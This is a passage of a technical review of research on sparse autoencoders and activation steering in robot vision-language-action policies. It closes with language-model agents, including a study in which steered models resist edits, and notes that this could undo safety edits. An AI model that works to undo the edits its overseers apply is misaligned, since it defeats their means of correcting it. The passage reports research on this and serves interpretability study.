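Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, ran this test on five VLAs in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tabletop tasks each. One of the VLAs, π0.5, plans 50 actions at a time in its action expert, a part of the network with a separate token for each action. They compared two main kinds of SAE, both with 64 active features. A per-token SAE encodes each token separately, while a mean-pooled SAE encodes the average over all tokens and writes the same reconstruction back to each.

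With the mean-pooled SAE, π0.5's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the SAE explained over 95% of the variance. The table gives success rates averaged over layers, with the SAE inserted at one layer at a time.

| Policy | No SAE | Per-token SAE | Mean-pooled SAE | Variance the per-token SAE misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% | 7.2% |
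| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% | 0.8% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 0.2% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% | 1.0% |

Averaging removes information about the phase of the movement. Grant and colleagues write that π0.5's averaged activations no longer distinguish approaching an object from handling it or finishing the task. The 95% figure probably doesn't reflect this loss, because they trained the mean-pooled SAE to reconstruct the average, which already lacked the differences between positions.

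A third kind of SAE gives cleaner evidence that a little missing variance can matter. It encodes each position separately but is also trained to produce similar codes at neighbouring time steps. In π0.5, it explained about 97% of the variance, but neighbouring codes became almost identical and the success rate fell to 71.5%. In GR00T, its reconstruction error was slightly smaller than the per-token SAE's, but the success rate was lower (76.2% against 80.0%).

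The policy succeeds more often when the SAE is allowed more active features per token. In a smaller test on two layers of π0.5, it succeeded in 109 of 240 rollouts with 32 active features and in 205 of 240 with 128, which is about the same as without an SAE. But more active features also make the SAE's output harder to interpret, and researchers use SAEs partly because a short list of features is easy to interpret.

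The mean-pooled results for X-VLA and GR00T, which average 80.4% and 82.6%, are less reliable than they look. Grant and colleagues say these results come from replacing the activations outright, but in separate single comparisons, outright replacement gave success rates of only 3.3% on X-VLA and 2.0% on GR00T. They don't explain the discrepancy. The collapse of π0.5 is much better established, because it appeared in all 16 combinations of suite, layer and sparsity that they tried.

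### Small errors and discrete actions

SAEs disrupt OpenVLA, an earlier open-source VLA, even more. Grant and colleagues trained SAEs that explained 87% to 96% of the variance in its activations, but inserting them reduced success to 0% at every layer except the last.

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with more accurate SAEs. With their SAE at layer 16, OpenVLA never succeeded, even though the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance. With an SAE at the last layer that explained 99.5%, OpenVLA succeeded 34.8% of the time, compared with 68.0% without an SAE.

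Both teams blame the way OpenVLA produces actions. It outputs each action as seven numbers in sequence, choosing the highest-scoring of 256 bins for each. A tiny error in the activations can change which bin scores highest, and later numbers depend on earlier ones. If each number had a 5% chance of changing, about 30% of actions would contain at least one change.

Feedback then makes the failure permanent. Jin and colleagues report that in failed rollouts, the commands typically drop to almost zero and stay there. When the arm doesn't move, the policy keeps receiving nearly the same image, so nothing in its input ends the stall.

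OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA retrained to output continuous actions, keeps most of its success with a per-token SAE. This supports the explanation, but OpenVLA-OFT also generates all its numbers at once, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the bins from the effect of generating numbers one at a time.

Jin and colleagues trained the SAEs on activations from the policy's own rollouts, and the SAEs reconstructed those activations almost perfectly, so unrepresentative recordings can't explain the collapse.

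Their results for π0.5 are more encouraging than those of Grant and colleagues. The success rate stayed above 95% at all eight layers they tested, compared with 96% to 97% without an SAE. Both teams used SAEs with 64 active features, but the total number of features, the training settings and the layers differed. A good rollout result therefore applies only to the SAE and layer tested, and a new SAE for the same policy needs its own test.

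When a policy collapses like this, it may have reached unrecoverable situations, or it may be acting badly in ordinary ones. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) tested this with a VLA that doesn't receive the arm's position as an input. This policy tracked recorded LIBERO demonstrations about as accurately as the full version, but succeeded in only 18.2% of rollouts on the object suite and 2.0% on the long tasks. The researchers restarted the simulator from snapshots of its failed rollouts, taken just before the grasp. The full policy completed 94.4% of them and the policy without the arm's position 5.6%, so nearly all the situations were still recoverable. Nobody seems to have run this test on a policy with an SAE inserted.

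### Injecting one task's activations into another

An SAE that preserves behaviour can still have misleading feature names. If a soup can always stood in the same place during training, a feature for the can and a feature for that place would be active in the same rollouts. Grant and colleagues argue that steering a single feature can't separate the two, so they replaced the activations wholesale:

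1. π0.5 completes task A, and the researchers record the activations in the last two layers of the action expert at every step.
2. The policy starts task B in a different scene.
3. At each step, the researchers overwrite the activations in those two layers with the ones recorded at the same step of task A.

They call this activation injection, and it extends activation patching from a single input to a whole episode. To score it, they check whether the resulting actions point more toward task A's actions or task B's, excluding near ties. The actions pointed more toward task A's in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, and the policy completed task B in only 2.6%. When random vectors of the same size were injected, the actions pointed more toward task A's about half the time, as expected by chance. A large disturbance alone therefore stops the policy from working without redirecting it toward task A.

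The effect is weaker in some other VLAs, with rates of 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T. OpenVLA-OFT's rate is 96.4%, but 77.9% if near ties count.

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a physical UR10e arm, with a version of π0.5 trained on seven tabletop tasks. They injected activations from a block-stacking task while instructing the arm to put a soft toy in a bowl, and vice versa. The arm followed the injected task in 26 of 26 rollouts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so without injection. They then moved the injected task's object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 rollouts, the arm went to the old position, where it closed on empty air or picked up the wrong block.

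Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy contains movement programs tied to fixed coordinates. However, they inject the recorded activations so late in the network that little computation is left to respond to the new scene. Like Diffusion Policy, π0.5 refines random noise into actions. When they also reused the recorded noise in simulation, the policy reproduced task A's actions exactly. This procedure is close to replaying recorded motor commands, which would take the arm to the old position regardless of how the policy had originally found it.

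The physical result shows that late activations specify a movement rather than an object to look for. Without injection, the arm reached the displaced object, so the result doesn't show that the policy normally ignores where objects are.

Some separate evidence suggests that the unedited policy relies on location. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which moving the objects cut π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%. In their own rollouts, naming a different object in the instruction did not detectably change where the arm ended up.

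This is a problem for any feature label that comes from rollouts in which the object never moves. An edit meant to strengthen "soup" might instead pull the arm towards a spot on the table, and it would look correct until someone moved the can. Testing the feature with the can in several places would show whether it represents the soup or the location.

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) sort SAE features into general ones and ones that memorise particular training episodes, in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. They classify each feature using statistics of its activity, which *Beyond Task Success* (2026) lists as the share of episodes in which the feature is active, how often it switches on, how long it stays on and how strongly it activates. Training on a small set of robot demonstrations produces more memorisation, and larger datasets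 produce more general features.

Swann and colleagues also report that steering features during rollouts changed the robot's behaviour. According to Grant and colleagues, steering features of π0.5 could influence which object a real arm chose when the instruction was empty. That is an easier test than overriding an instruction that names a different object.

Grant and colleagues found that dataset size had no effect in their own experiment. Injection redirected π0.5 in all 54 episodes, whether they had fine-tuned it on 168 demonstrations or 1,693. The two findings are compatible, because an intervention close to replay should work on almost any competent policy, however much it has memorised.

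### Four ways to choose a feature

An SAE can have thousands of features, and testing each one in rollouts would take too long. Jin and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which to test. They first found key moments in each rollout from the path of the robot's hand, such as a grasp or a release, and grouped similar moments into events. They then selected features by one of these rules:

- **Event-aligned:** the feature's activity spikes or switches at events.
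- **Window-mean:** the feature is highly active around events.
- **Task-mean:** the feature is highly active throughout the task.
- **Random live:** a random choice among features that are active at least once and that none of the other rules selected.

For each rule, they removed the top three or five features one at a time and ran the policy. They wrote only the change back into the network:

h′ = h + D(z′) − D(z)

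This keeps what the SAE fails to reconstruct, so the method avoids the damage that full reconstruction does to OpenVLA. The table gives success rates, with ranges over four layers for the two parts of π0.5.

| Where the feature is | No edit | Event-aligned | Window-mean | Task-mean | Random live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision-language part | about 97% | 94–96% | 95–97% | 94–97% | about 96% |
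| π0.5, action expert | 96.4% | 0–15% | 0–0.2% | 0–0.2% | 73–96% |

In OpenVLA, timing was clearly more informative than overall activity. No single feature mattered much in π0.5's vision-language part, but nearly every highly active feature was essential in its action expert, where the event-aligned rule did no better than the simpler ones.

These results don't show whether the SAE found anything special. Zeroing a very active feature changes the activations more than zeroing a quiet one, so the size of the edit could explain some of the collapse. Jin and colleagues checked this with a milder edit that reduced one selected feature to 60% of its value, and compared it with equally large changes along other directions. In the last layer of π0.5's action expert, success fell from 99.0% to 77.0% with the SAE feature, to 79.5% with a direction from principal component analysis (which finds the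 directions of greatest variance), and to 89.0% with a random direction. About half of the SAE feature's effect would therefore have occurred with a random edit of the same size.

The selected features weren't specific to one task either. Jin and colleagues picked features from an event in one task and suppressed them in that task and in a different one. For π0.5, success fell by 24.0 points in the original task and 26.9 in the other, and for OpenVLA it fell by 17.8 and 17.3. The features seem to contribute to general skills such as reaching and grasping.

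A weaker edit doesn't necessarily give fine control. When Jin and colleagues scaled a feature in the action expert from zero back to its normal value, the success rate rose from near zero to normal over a narrow range of scaling values. They therefore limited the edit strengths they tried on a real arm, where a slightly excessive edit could cause large, unstable movements.

A feature with a convincing label may also have little effect on whether the robot succeeds. When Grant and colleagues removed features of π0.5 whose activity best distinguished tasks involving a given concept, the success rate stayed at 93%. Removing features that best predicted motor commands lowered it by 14 percentage points.

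### Breaking a task versus repairing one

Nearly all of these edits made the robot perform worse. This can show that a feature matters, but not that amplifying it would help. Showing that an edit fixes the policy requires rollouts in which the unedited policy fails and the edited one succeeds.

Jin and colleagues did find edits that changed a movement without breaking the task. Amplifying one feature in π0.5's action expert by half made the arm lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher, and the policy still succeeded in all 30 rollouts. This feature came from the random sample, so its effect is not evidence that the ranking works. The policy already succeeded at this task, so the result shows that the edit can control a movement, not that it can repair a failure. In a follow-up with different features, amplifying one raised a bowl by only 0.9 centimetres, and amplifying another raised a milk carton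 no more reliably than amplifying a random feature did.

Features linked to failures are more natural targets. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) identifies features that stay weak in successful rollouts but are strongly active around a type of failure it calls state hallucination. It proposes unlearning to fix this. The activity pattern alone can't justify unlearning, because the failure might cause the activity rather than result from it.

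Instruction following is a promising target for repairs, because VLAs often encode an instruction without following it. Grant and colleagues could identify the type of instruction from late activations with over 99% accuracy. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 rollouts.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined where π0.5 and the newer GR00T N1.7 process instructions. They altered the instructions for 10,000 recorded LIBERO steps, patched activations between the original and altered versions, and measured the error in the predicted actions, but ran no rollouts. Both models responded strongly when the instruction was empty or when "left" and "right" were swapped, but much less when it named an object that wasn't in the scene.

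In Grant and colleagues' rollouts on the same suite of tasks, an empty instruction cut π0.5's success rate from 86.4% to 56.6%.

Wulff and Cangelosi also tested attribution patching, a faster method that uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching. Its estimates correlated closely with the measured effects in GR00T N1.7 (r = 0.95) but hardly at all in π0.5 (r = 0.09). Researchers who use it to decide where to edit π0.5 could easily pick the wrong layer.

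Grant and colleagues provide the best evidence of an edit that helps. They replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler in scenes that offered several possible tasks, and the policy completed the intended task in 12 of 150 rollouts. They then computed a single direction from the difference between activations with the real instruction and with the filler, and added it to an early layer of the vision-language part. Success rose to 113 of 150, close to the 139 of 150 with the real instruction. A random direction of the same size gave 6 successes, and a direction from a different task gave 2. Similar edits worked on three of the other four VLAs, but not on OpenVLA-OFT.

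SAE features can carry much of this signal. At a slightly later layer of π0.5, a direction built from 32 SAE features gave 64 successes, compared with 74 for the original direction. The choice of SAE also matters. In X-VLA, the edit still worked in 54 of 90 rollouts after per-token reconstruction, but in only 2 of 90 after mean-pooled reconstruction.

These edits repair damage that the researchers caused by removing the instruction. Computing the direction also required rollouts with the correct instruction in the same scene, so the policy could already do the task. Grant and colleagues did not test whether the edit can override a conflicting instruction, which is closer to what a safety fix would have to do.

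## Can a fixed steering edit hold for a whole episode?

The edit that restored π0.5's missing instruction was a fixed direction, computed once and added at every step. Researchers have also tried fixed edits to change how a robot moves, for example to make it lift higher or go faster. This is harder because the right height or speed changes during a task, so some recent methods adjust the edit while the robot acts.

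### Clamping the neurons for "up" and "fast"

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found their edits in the weights of VLAs, without using any robot data. Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward network, which computes

FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

Here x is the network's input, fᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i, and wᵢ is that neuron's fixed vector. The model's output layer can turn wᵢ into a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. If the highest-scoring entries are "up", "Up" and "UP", Häon and colleagues treat it as a neuron for "up".

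They then choose a set S of such neurons, by hand or by clustering, and clamp them, which means replacing each activation with the same constant α. The output changes by

Σ (α − fᵢ(x)) wᵢ, summed over the neurons in S

Clamping therefore pushes the activations towards the concept and also removes the information about the current situation that those neurons normally pass to later layers. In the lane-keeping example, an edit that removed similar information weakened the car's feedback and caused it to drive off the road.

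In simulation, Häon and colleagues clamped neurons of OpenVLA on ten long LIBERO tasks. The robot's hand moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" neurons clamped than with the "slow" ones. This compares two edits, so it doesn't show how far either departs from the unedited policy. The standardised effect size ranged from −0.09 to 1.42 across settings, so in at least one the effect was close to zero or slightly reversed. Clamping "up" neurons in the later half of the layers moved the hand much further than clamping those in the earlier half (0.086 against 0.007).

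They also tested a physical UR5 arm with π0-FAST, a VLA that outputs its actions as tokens. They fine-tuned the model on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, without labelling the variation. Clamping six "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy penguin lower than in any other condition, while clamping "high" neurons made little difference. Clamping random neurons also changed little, so the effect of the "low" neurons wasn't just a result of disturbing the model.

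The speed test on the UR5 is weaker evidence. At each step, Häon and colleagues computed the actions that every edited version would take, but the arm carried out only the unedited policy's action. The "slow" edit made the computed movements smaller. In the notation of the first section, this test estimates the first bracket, the effect of different actions in the states that the original policy reaches, but not the second.

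Häon and colleagues report no success rates, so their study doesn't show whether the edits reduce task success. They warn that a cluster can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

### Why the right strength keeps changing

Suppose that a policy tends to return the hand to its usual height, and let y be the hand's distance above that height. An edit adds a constant push c at each step:

y′ = ay + c

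The hand settles at y = c/(1 − a). With a push of c = 2 centimetres, it settles 4 centimetres higher if a = 0.5, but 20 centimetres higher if a = 0.9. A real policy may correct the hand's height strongly while grasping an object and only weakly while carrying it. The same edit would then move the hand very little during the grasp and much too far during the carry.

The desired height also changes during an episode. To put a mug in a microwave, a robot has to lift the mug off the table but keep it below the top of the opening. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) gives this task as an example where a strong fixed edit raised the arm too far and made it hit the microwave. An unusually high arm also gives the camera a view that may be rare in the training data, so the rest of the policy may act badly too.

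A fixed edit also has trouble controlling speed, because OpenVLA chooses each action from the instruction and a single current image, which doesn't show how fast the arm is moving. Clamping "fast" neurons can make each commanded movement larger, but the network can't detect when the arm has reached the desired speed.

### CTRL-STEER: measuring the error and adjusting

Babu and colleagues' method, CTRL-STEER, adds a controller outside the network. At each step it measures the height or speed cₜ, compares it with a target c\*, and uses the error eₜ = c\* − cₜ to set the value at which ten motion-related neurons are clamped:

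αₜ = K_P eₜ + K_I (e₀ + … + eₜ) + K_D (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

Engineers call this a PID controller, after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. The proportional term responds to the current error. The integral term keeps growing while an error persists, so in the example above it would raise the push until the hand reached its target, whatever the value of a. The derivative term responds to how quickly the error is changing, which helps prevent overshooting. Babu and colleagues set the three gains to 4, 0.5 and 1, and limit α to between 0 and 20.

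The targets are twice the hand's initial height and a speed of 30 centimetres per second. The unedited policy never reached either, so the error stays positive. If the hand remains about a metre below its target, α reaches its limit of 20 after about 32 steps, in an episode that can last 900. If the integral covers only the last 20 steps, which may be what "a control horizon of 20" means, α settles near 14. In both cases, the controller would apply an almost constant edit for most of the episode.

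They also trained a second controller with reinforcement learning. It starts from the PID controller's output, sets a separate value for each neuron, and is rewarded for height or speed and for completing the task. Each task has its own controller. The inputs are the ten neurons' activations, their latest changes, the previous edit and the fraction of the episode that has passed. The controller doesn't receive measured height or speed, so any error in how the neurons represent them also affects its edits.

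The table averages the results over four LIBERO suites, with 800 rollouts per condition.

| Edit to OpenVLA | Success, height edit | Average height | Success, speed edit | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.37% | 0.79 m | 71.37% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Fixed at 5 | 70.75% | 0.79 m | 71.63% | 14.4 cm/s |
| Fixed at 10 | 71.25% | 0.79 m | 57.88% | 14.1 cm/s |
| Fixed at 20 | 27.37% | 0.76 m | 1.88% | 12.3 cm/s |
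| PID controller | 71.00% | 0.79 m | 72.50% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Learned controller | 73.88% | 0.79 m | 76.12% | 14.2 cm/s |

The strongest fixed edit nearly always made the task fail when it targeted speed, with a success rate of 1.8% (Babu and colleagues). On average, the strongest edit did not make the arm move faster or higher.

They argue that averages hide the effect of steering, and prefer measures such as the area between the hand's path and a height threshold. But this area accumulates over time, so an arm that fails and hovers until the episode ends can score highly. On X-VLA, another VLA, the strongest fixed edit increased the area from 162 to 627, while average height fell slightly and success fell from 59% to 25%.

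Both controllers, like a weak fixed edit, kept the success rate up but left average height and speed almost unchanged. On LIBERO, the controllers seem to have preserved task success mainly by steering very little. They may have steered so little because Babu and colleagues searched for neurons that match "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward" together. If the final ten neurons include opposites, the PID controller pushes in both directions at once.

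The learned controller's success rate was higher by 2.5 points for height and 4.75 points for speed. The height gain could easily be chance, but a gain as large as the one for speed would occur by chance only about 3% of the time if the rollouts were independent. Since the reward includes task success, the controller may have found edits that help the robot finish its task without making it faster. Controllers trained without the PID starting point averaged a 71.0% success rate, no better than the unedited policy.

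The evidence for feedback is stronger in a second set of tasks, which involve pick-and-place and are based on the Bridge dataset. The learned controller raised average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 centimetres per second, and the success rate rose from 40% to 48.9%. The strongest fixed edit reached 25.2 centimetres per second, but the success rate fell to 14.9%.

### A filter built from successes and failures

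Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, set out to make policies succeed more often, so their study tests a fix directly. They ran each policy 15 times per task, recorded the activations at one layer, and separated successful rollouts from failed ones. For each group, they computed the covariance matrix R, which describes how the activations vary, and then a matrix called a conceptor:

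C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

Multiplying activations by C filters them. A direction with variance λ keeps a share λ/(λ + a⁻²) of its size, so directions that vary a lot pass almost unchanged and directions that vary little shrink towards zero. The number a sets how much variation is enough. They then combine the conceptors for success and failure into one that keeps directions prominent in successes but not in failures:

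C_steer = (C_success⁻¹ + (I − C_failure)⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

h′ = (1 − β)h + βC_steer h

With β = 0.1, a common choice, COAST shrinks h by up to 10% along most directions and largely preserves it along the few associated with success. The matrix stays fixed throughout the episode, but the size of the change depends on h. One version uses a different matrix at each stage of turning noise into an action, but reuses the same set of matrices throughout the episode.

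The table shows average success rates for the better of the two versions that use failures and for a simpler filter built from successes alone. MetaWorld and RoboCasa are simulated benchmarks of tabletop and kitchen tasks.

| Policy | Benchmark | No edit | COAST | Successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO, ten long tasks | 43% | 80% | 63% |
| π0-FAST | LIBERO, nine long tasks | 62% | 84% | 76% |
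| π0.5 | MetaWorld, 26 tasks | 57% | 82% | 72% |
| π0-FAST | MetaWorld, 27 tasks | 57% | 70% | 68% |
| π0.5 | RoboCasa, seven tasks | 40% | 55% | 56% |
| GR00T N1.5 | RoboCasa, seven tasks | 59% | 75% | 73% |
| Diffusion Policy | RoboCasa, seven tasks | 32% | 46% | 39% |

In full rollouts on three tasks with a real robot arm, success rose by an average of 40 percentage points, with 15 trials per task. Fine-tuning on the same 15 rollouts often made a policy worse.

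The LIBERO and MetaWorld policies came from early in training, because fully trained ones rarely fail on those benchmarks. Further training may therefore have produced some of the same gains. The RoboCasa policies had finished training, so their improvements of 14 to 16 points are more relevant to deployed policies.

Miao and colleagues may also have chosen and scored the settings on the same rollouts. They say they chose them on the original 15 rollouts and tested them on 30 new ones. But their MetaWorld table captions describe the figures as the best results from a sweep of settings, and every success rate for π0.5 on MetaWorld is a multiple of 1/15. With 30 rollouts, about half the rates should fall between those multiples. If they scored nine settings on 15 rollouts each and reported the best score from those same rollouts, the average success rate would rise by roughly 15 percentage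 points even if the edit did nothing.

A control with random directions makes it unlikely that selection explains all of COAST's gain over the unedited policy. The control shrank the activations by the same amounts as COAST but preserved random directions, and its results also came from a sweep. On the MetaWorld tasks it averaged 55%, compared with 58% for the unedited policy and 80% for COAST in the same comparison. Selection could still explain the whole gain only if random filtering did serious harm that the sweep happened to cancel out.

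Miao and colleagues also applied one task's filter to other tasks and reported large gains. Some of these can't be right as printed, such as an 80-point gain on a task with a 60% baseline, which would bring the result above 100%.

A smaller test covered four tasks that π0-FAST had failed in all 16 unedited rollouts. With the directions associated with failure suppressed, the policy at the best setting succeeded in 38% of rollouts on one task, 12% and 6% on two others, and none on the fourth. It evidently already had some of the ability it needed for three of these tasks.

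### Steering a robot after it gets lost

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) examines robots that follow directions such as "go down the hall and stop by the window". One model, AwareVLN, sometimes writes out its reasoning before choosing an action. It did this at 12% of decisions with its usual camera, but at only 3% with a fisheye camera like the one on the study's robot.

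The steering direction was the difference between the model's average activations when it reasoned and when it acted directly, computed using only simulated data from the usual camera. It was added while the model produced its first output token. On 306 simulated decisions with the fisheye camera, this edit raised the rate of reasoning to between 20% and 100%, depending on its strength. Random directions never raised the rate above 3%.

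On the real robot, AwareVLN first tried each route without the edit. If an operator judged that the robot was stuck in a loop or had taken a wrong turn it would not recover from, the team switched on the edit and let the robot continue. The success rate rose from 37.2% to 74.4%. These figures match 16 successes in 43 trials without the edit, followed by 16 recoveries from the remaining 27.

This procedure can't lower the number of successes, because trials that succeeded without the edit stayed successes and every failed trial got a second chance with the edit on. The results show that the robot could recover with the edit on, but the doubling of the success rate combines the effect of steering with that of the second chance.

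To separate them, the team could randomly choose, after each failure, whether to switch on the edit or let the unedited policy continue for the same amount of time. If second attempts without steering succeeded as often as first attempts, about ten of the 27 would recover and the total would reach about 60%. Steering would then account for roughly six recovered trials instead of 16. Fewer than ten might recover without steering, because the policy had already failed on these routes and may keep looping if it is stuck in a loop. Steering with a random direction of the same size would test whether any disturbance breaks the loop. Forcing the first token to begin a passage of reasoning would test whether an internal edit is necessary.

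Another set of trials with the edit on from the start would show whether it worsens the robot's performance on routes it can already follow. The edit also currently depends on a person to recognise failure, and most deployed robots won't have that kind of feedback.

Makowski and colleagues also found that a model less affected by a change offline can lose more performance in closed loop. They blurred the images that each model stores from earlier in a route. On recorded routes, the blurring changed AwareVLN's actions less than those of a similar model, NaVILA. But in rollouts with 90% of the stored images blurred, AwareVLN's success rate fell further, from 58% to 16%, while NaVILA's fell from 50% to 14%.

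### Quadrotors that edit their own activations

Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, compared fixed and varying edits more directly. They started with a policy that flies eight simulated quadrotors to their goals around obstacles. Their method, CLAE, leaves this policy unchanged and trains a second one to edit its SAE features at every step:

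zⱼ′ = mⱼzⱼ + cⱼ

The second policy, trained by reinforcement learning in full rollouts, chooses the multiplier mⱼ and the offset cⱼ for a small set of features whose activity correlates with the target behaviour. One target behaviour was for the quadrotors to fly in two square formations of four. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated environments, and an error of 0 means perfect squares.

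| Method | Formation error | Episodes without collisions | Robots that reach their goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.280 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| SAE inserted, no edit | 0.284 | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Fixed push along one SAE feature | 0.466 | 22.3% | 0.0% |
| State-dependent push from a linear probe | 0.315 | 95.8% | 97.2% |
| Learned offsets only | 0.096 | 76.4% | 81.4% |
| CLAE | 0.086 | 98.5% | 99.4% |
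| Learned corrections to rotor commands | 0.247 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| Fine-tuned policy | 0.199 | 93.5% | 89.0% |

The SAE alone did no harm, unlike the SAEs in OpenVLA, so the differences between the edits are easier to interpret. The fixed push made the formation worse and prevented every robot from reaching its goal safely. A fixed edit did less damage when the aim was to follow a changing speed profile. It left safe arrivals almost unchanged (88.2% against 88.8%) but reduced the speed error only from 0.322 to 0.305 metres per second, whereas CLAE reduced it to 0.085.

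Varying the edit with the robot's state wasn't enough to produce the gain. The probe-based push varies with how far the probe's reading is from a target, but it didn't improve the formation. Unlike the probe-based push, CLAE also learned from the consequences of its edits in rollouts.

CLAE also had extra information. For formations, its editing policy receives the positions and velocities of all three teammates, while the original policy receives only those of its two nearest neighbours. For speed, it receives the difference from the reference profile, which no constant edit could follow. The comparison with a fixed push therefore mixes the effects of feedback, training in rollouts and better information. Training a constant set of multipliers and offsets with the same reward for the same number of steps would isolate the value of adjusting the edit during an episode.

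The corrections to rotor commands achieved much less than CLAE, even though they had the same information, reward and training budget. In this setting, at least, editing activations was more effective than adjusting the policy's outputs.

The method also worked for avoiding surveillance cameras, a goal the original policy had never encountered. Total exposure to the cameras fell by 68%, while safe arrivals fell from 92.4% to 91.2%. When the cameras covered most of the space, some quadrotors avoided them by stopping short of their destinations. Das and colleagues also demonstrated the formation edit on four small physical quadrotors, which stayed together where the unedited policy split them around an obstacle.

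### Do edits derived from rollouts work better?

The edits with the clearest benefits in these studies, COAST and CLAE, came from rollouts. Häon and colleagues found theirs in the weights and didn't show that the robot completed more tasks. Rollouts have an advantage as a source because they contain the policy's own mistakes and what happened next. But the studies also differ in their policies, tasks and types of edit, so comparing them can't establish that the source caused the better results.

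The baselines in COAST show that using rollouts isn't sufficient. Miao and colleagues computed both a standard steering vector and the COAST edit from successful and failed rollouts. The standard vector raised π0.5's success on LIBERO only from 43% to 47%, while COAST reached 80%.

The filter built only from successes offers the closest comparison between the policy's own data and expert demonstrations, which also contain only successes. Adding failures improved π0.5's success rate by 17 points on LIBERO and 10 on MetaWorld, but made no real difference on RoboCasa, so failures can supply useful information that demonstrations lack. Because the successes came from the policy itself, the comparison doesn't show whether an expert's successes would have worked as well.

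None of these five studies makes that comparison directly. Doing so would require three filters for the same layer of the same policy, all tuned with the same number of rollouts. The first would use expert demonstrations, the second the policy's own successes, and the third both its successes and its failures. Running all three from the same new starting positions would separate the benefit of using on-policy states from the benefit of including failures.

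The third filter should use only activations from before each failure, because later activations may reflect the failure's consequences, such as a dropped object lying on the floor.

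## Does the same gap appear when language models act as agents?

A language model is also a policy. Its observation is the context, meaning all of its current input text, and its action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Each token is added to the context before the model generates the next one. When the model works as an agent, it also generates tool calls, such as a web search or a command to run, and a program adds the results to the context. A rollout is a whole conversation or task, and the logged states are fixed prompts or saved transcripts.

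Suppose an edit makes an agent search the web less often. A researcher can check on saved transcripts that the edited model is less likely to start a search at each point, but those transcripts still contain the results of all the earlier searches. Once deployed, the edited model has to continue without the results of the searches it skipped. It may guess the missing information and base later steps on that guess.

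### Mistakes that stay in the context

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether a model's own mistakes lead to more mistakes. Each model was given a list of five-letter words with a number for each. In every turn it received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take about 69 turns to make a mistake in half of its runs.

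Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, even though an answer counted as correct if it added the new number properly to a wrong total. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even for very large models such as DeepSeek-V3, which were almost perfect after an error-free history. The lane-keeping car's errors compound because they take it to unfamiliar places, whereas the language model's errors seem to do so because they give it a pattern to continue.

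Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that 48% of the failures in ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA resemble this effect. These are rough judgements, since an agent can repeat a failed action for other reasons.

The parallel with cars and robots weakens for models that reason in writing before they answer. Qwen3 models that do this kept a steady accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting old turns from the context also helped models that don't reason, and there is no equivalent for a car that has drifted to the edge of the road. But deleting text doesn't restore a file that an agent has erased, and models can't be relied on to recover in ordinary conversation. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites work by Laban and others in which models that went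 wrong did not recover.

Models can sometimes correct errors that an edit causes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering every token towards an unrelated SAE feature, such as one for body positions. In 3.8% of its answers, Llama-3.3-70B broke off, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a better answer. The four smaller models did this in fewer than 1% of theirs. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials.

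They then had the unsteered model continue the beginnings of answers that the steered model had later corrected. This resembles resetting a robot simulator to snapshots from failed rollouts, because it separates the situation from the policy acting in it. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer. With steering still on, the model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases and improved the answer about half the time. The off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, and continued steering makes the correction less likely to work.

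McKenzie and colleagues suggest that this ability could also undo a useful edit, but they did not test edits meant to improve safety. When they told Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it went off-topic, it restarted in 31.7% of its answers, up from 7.4%. A fix that works on plain prompts might therefore be less effective in an agent instructed to check its own work.

### Corrections inside and outside the context

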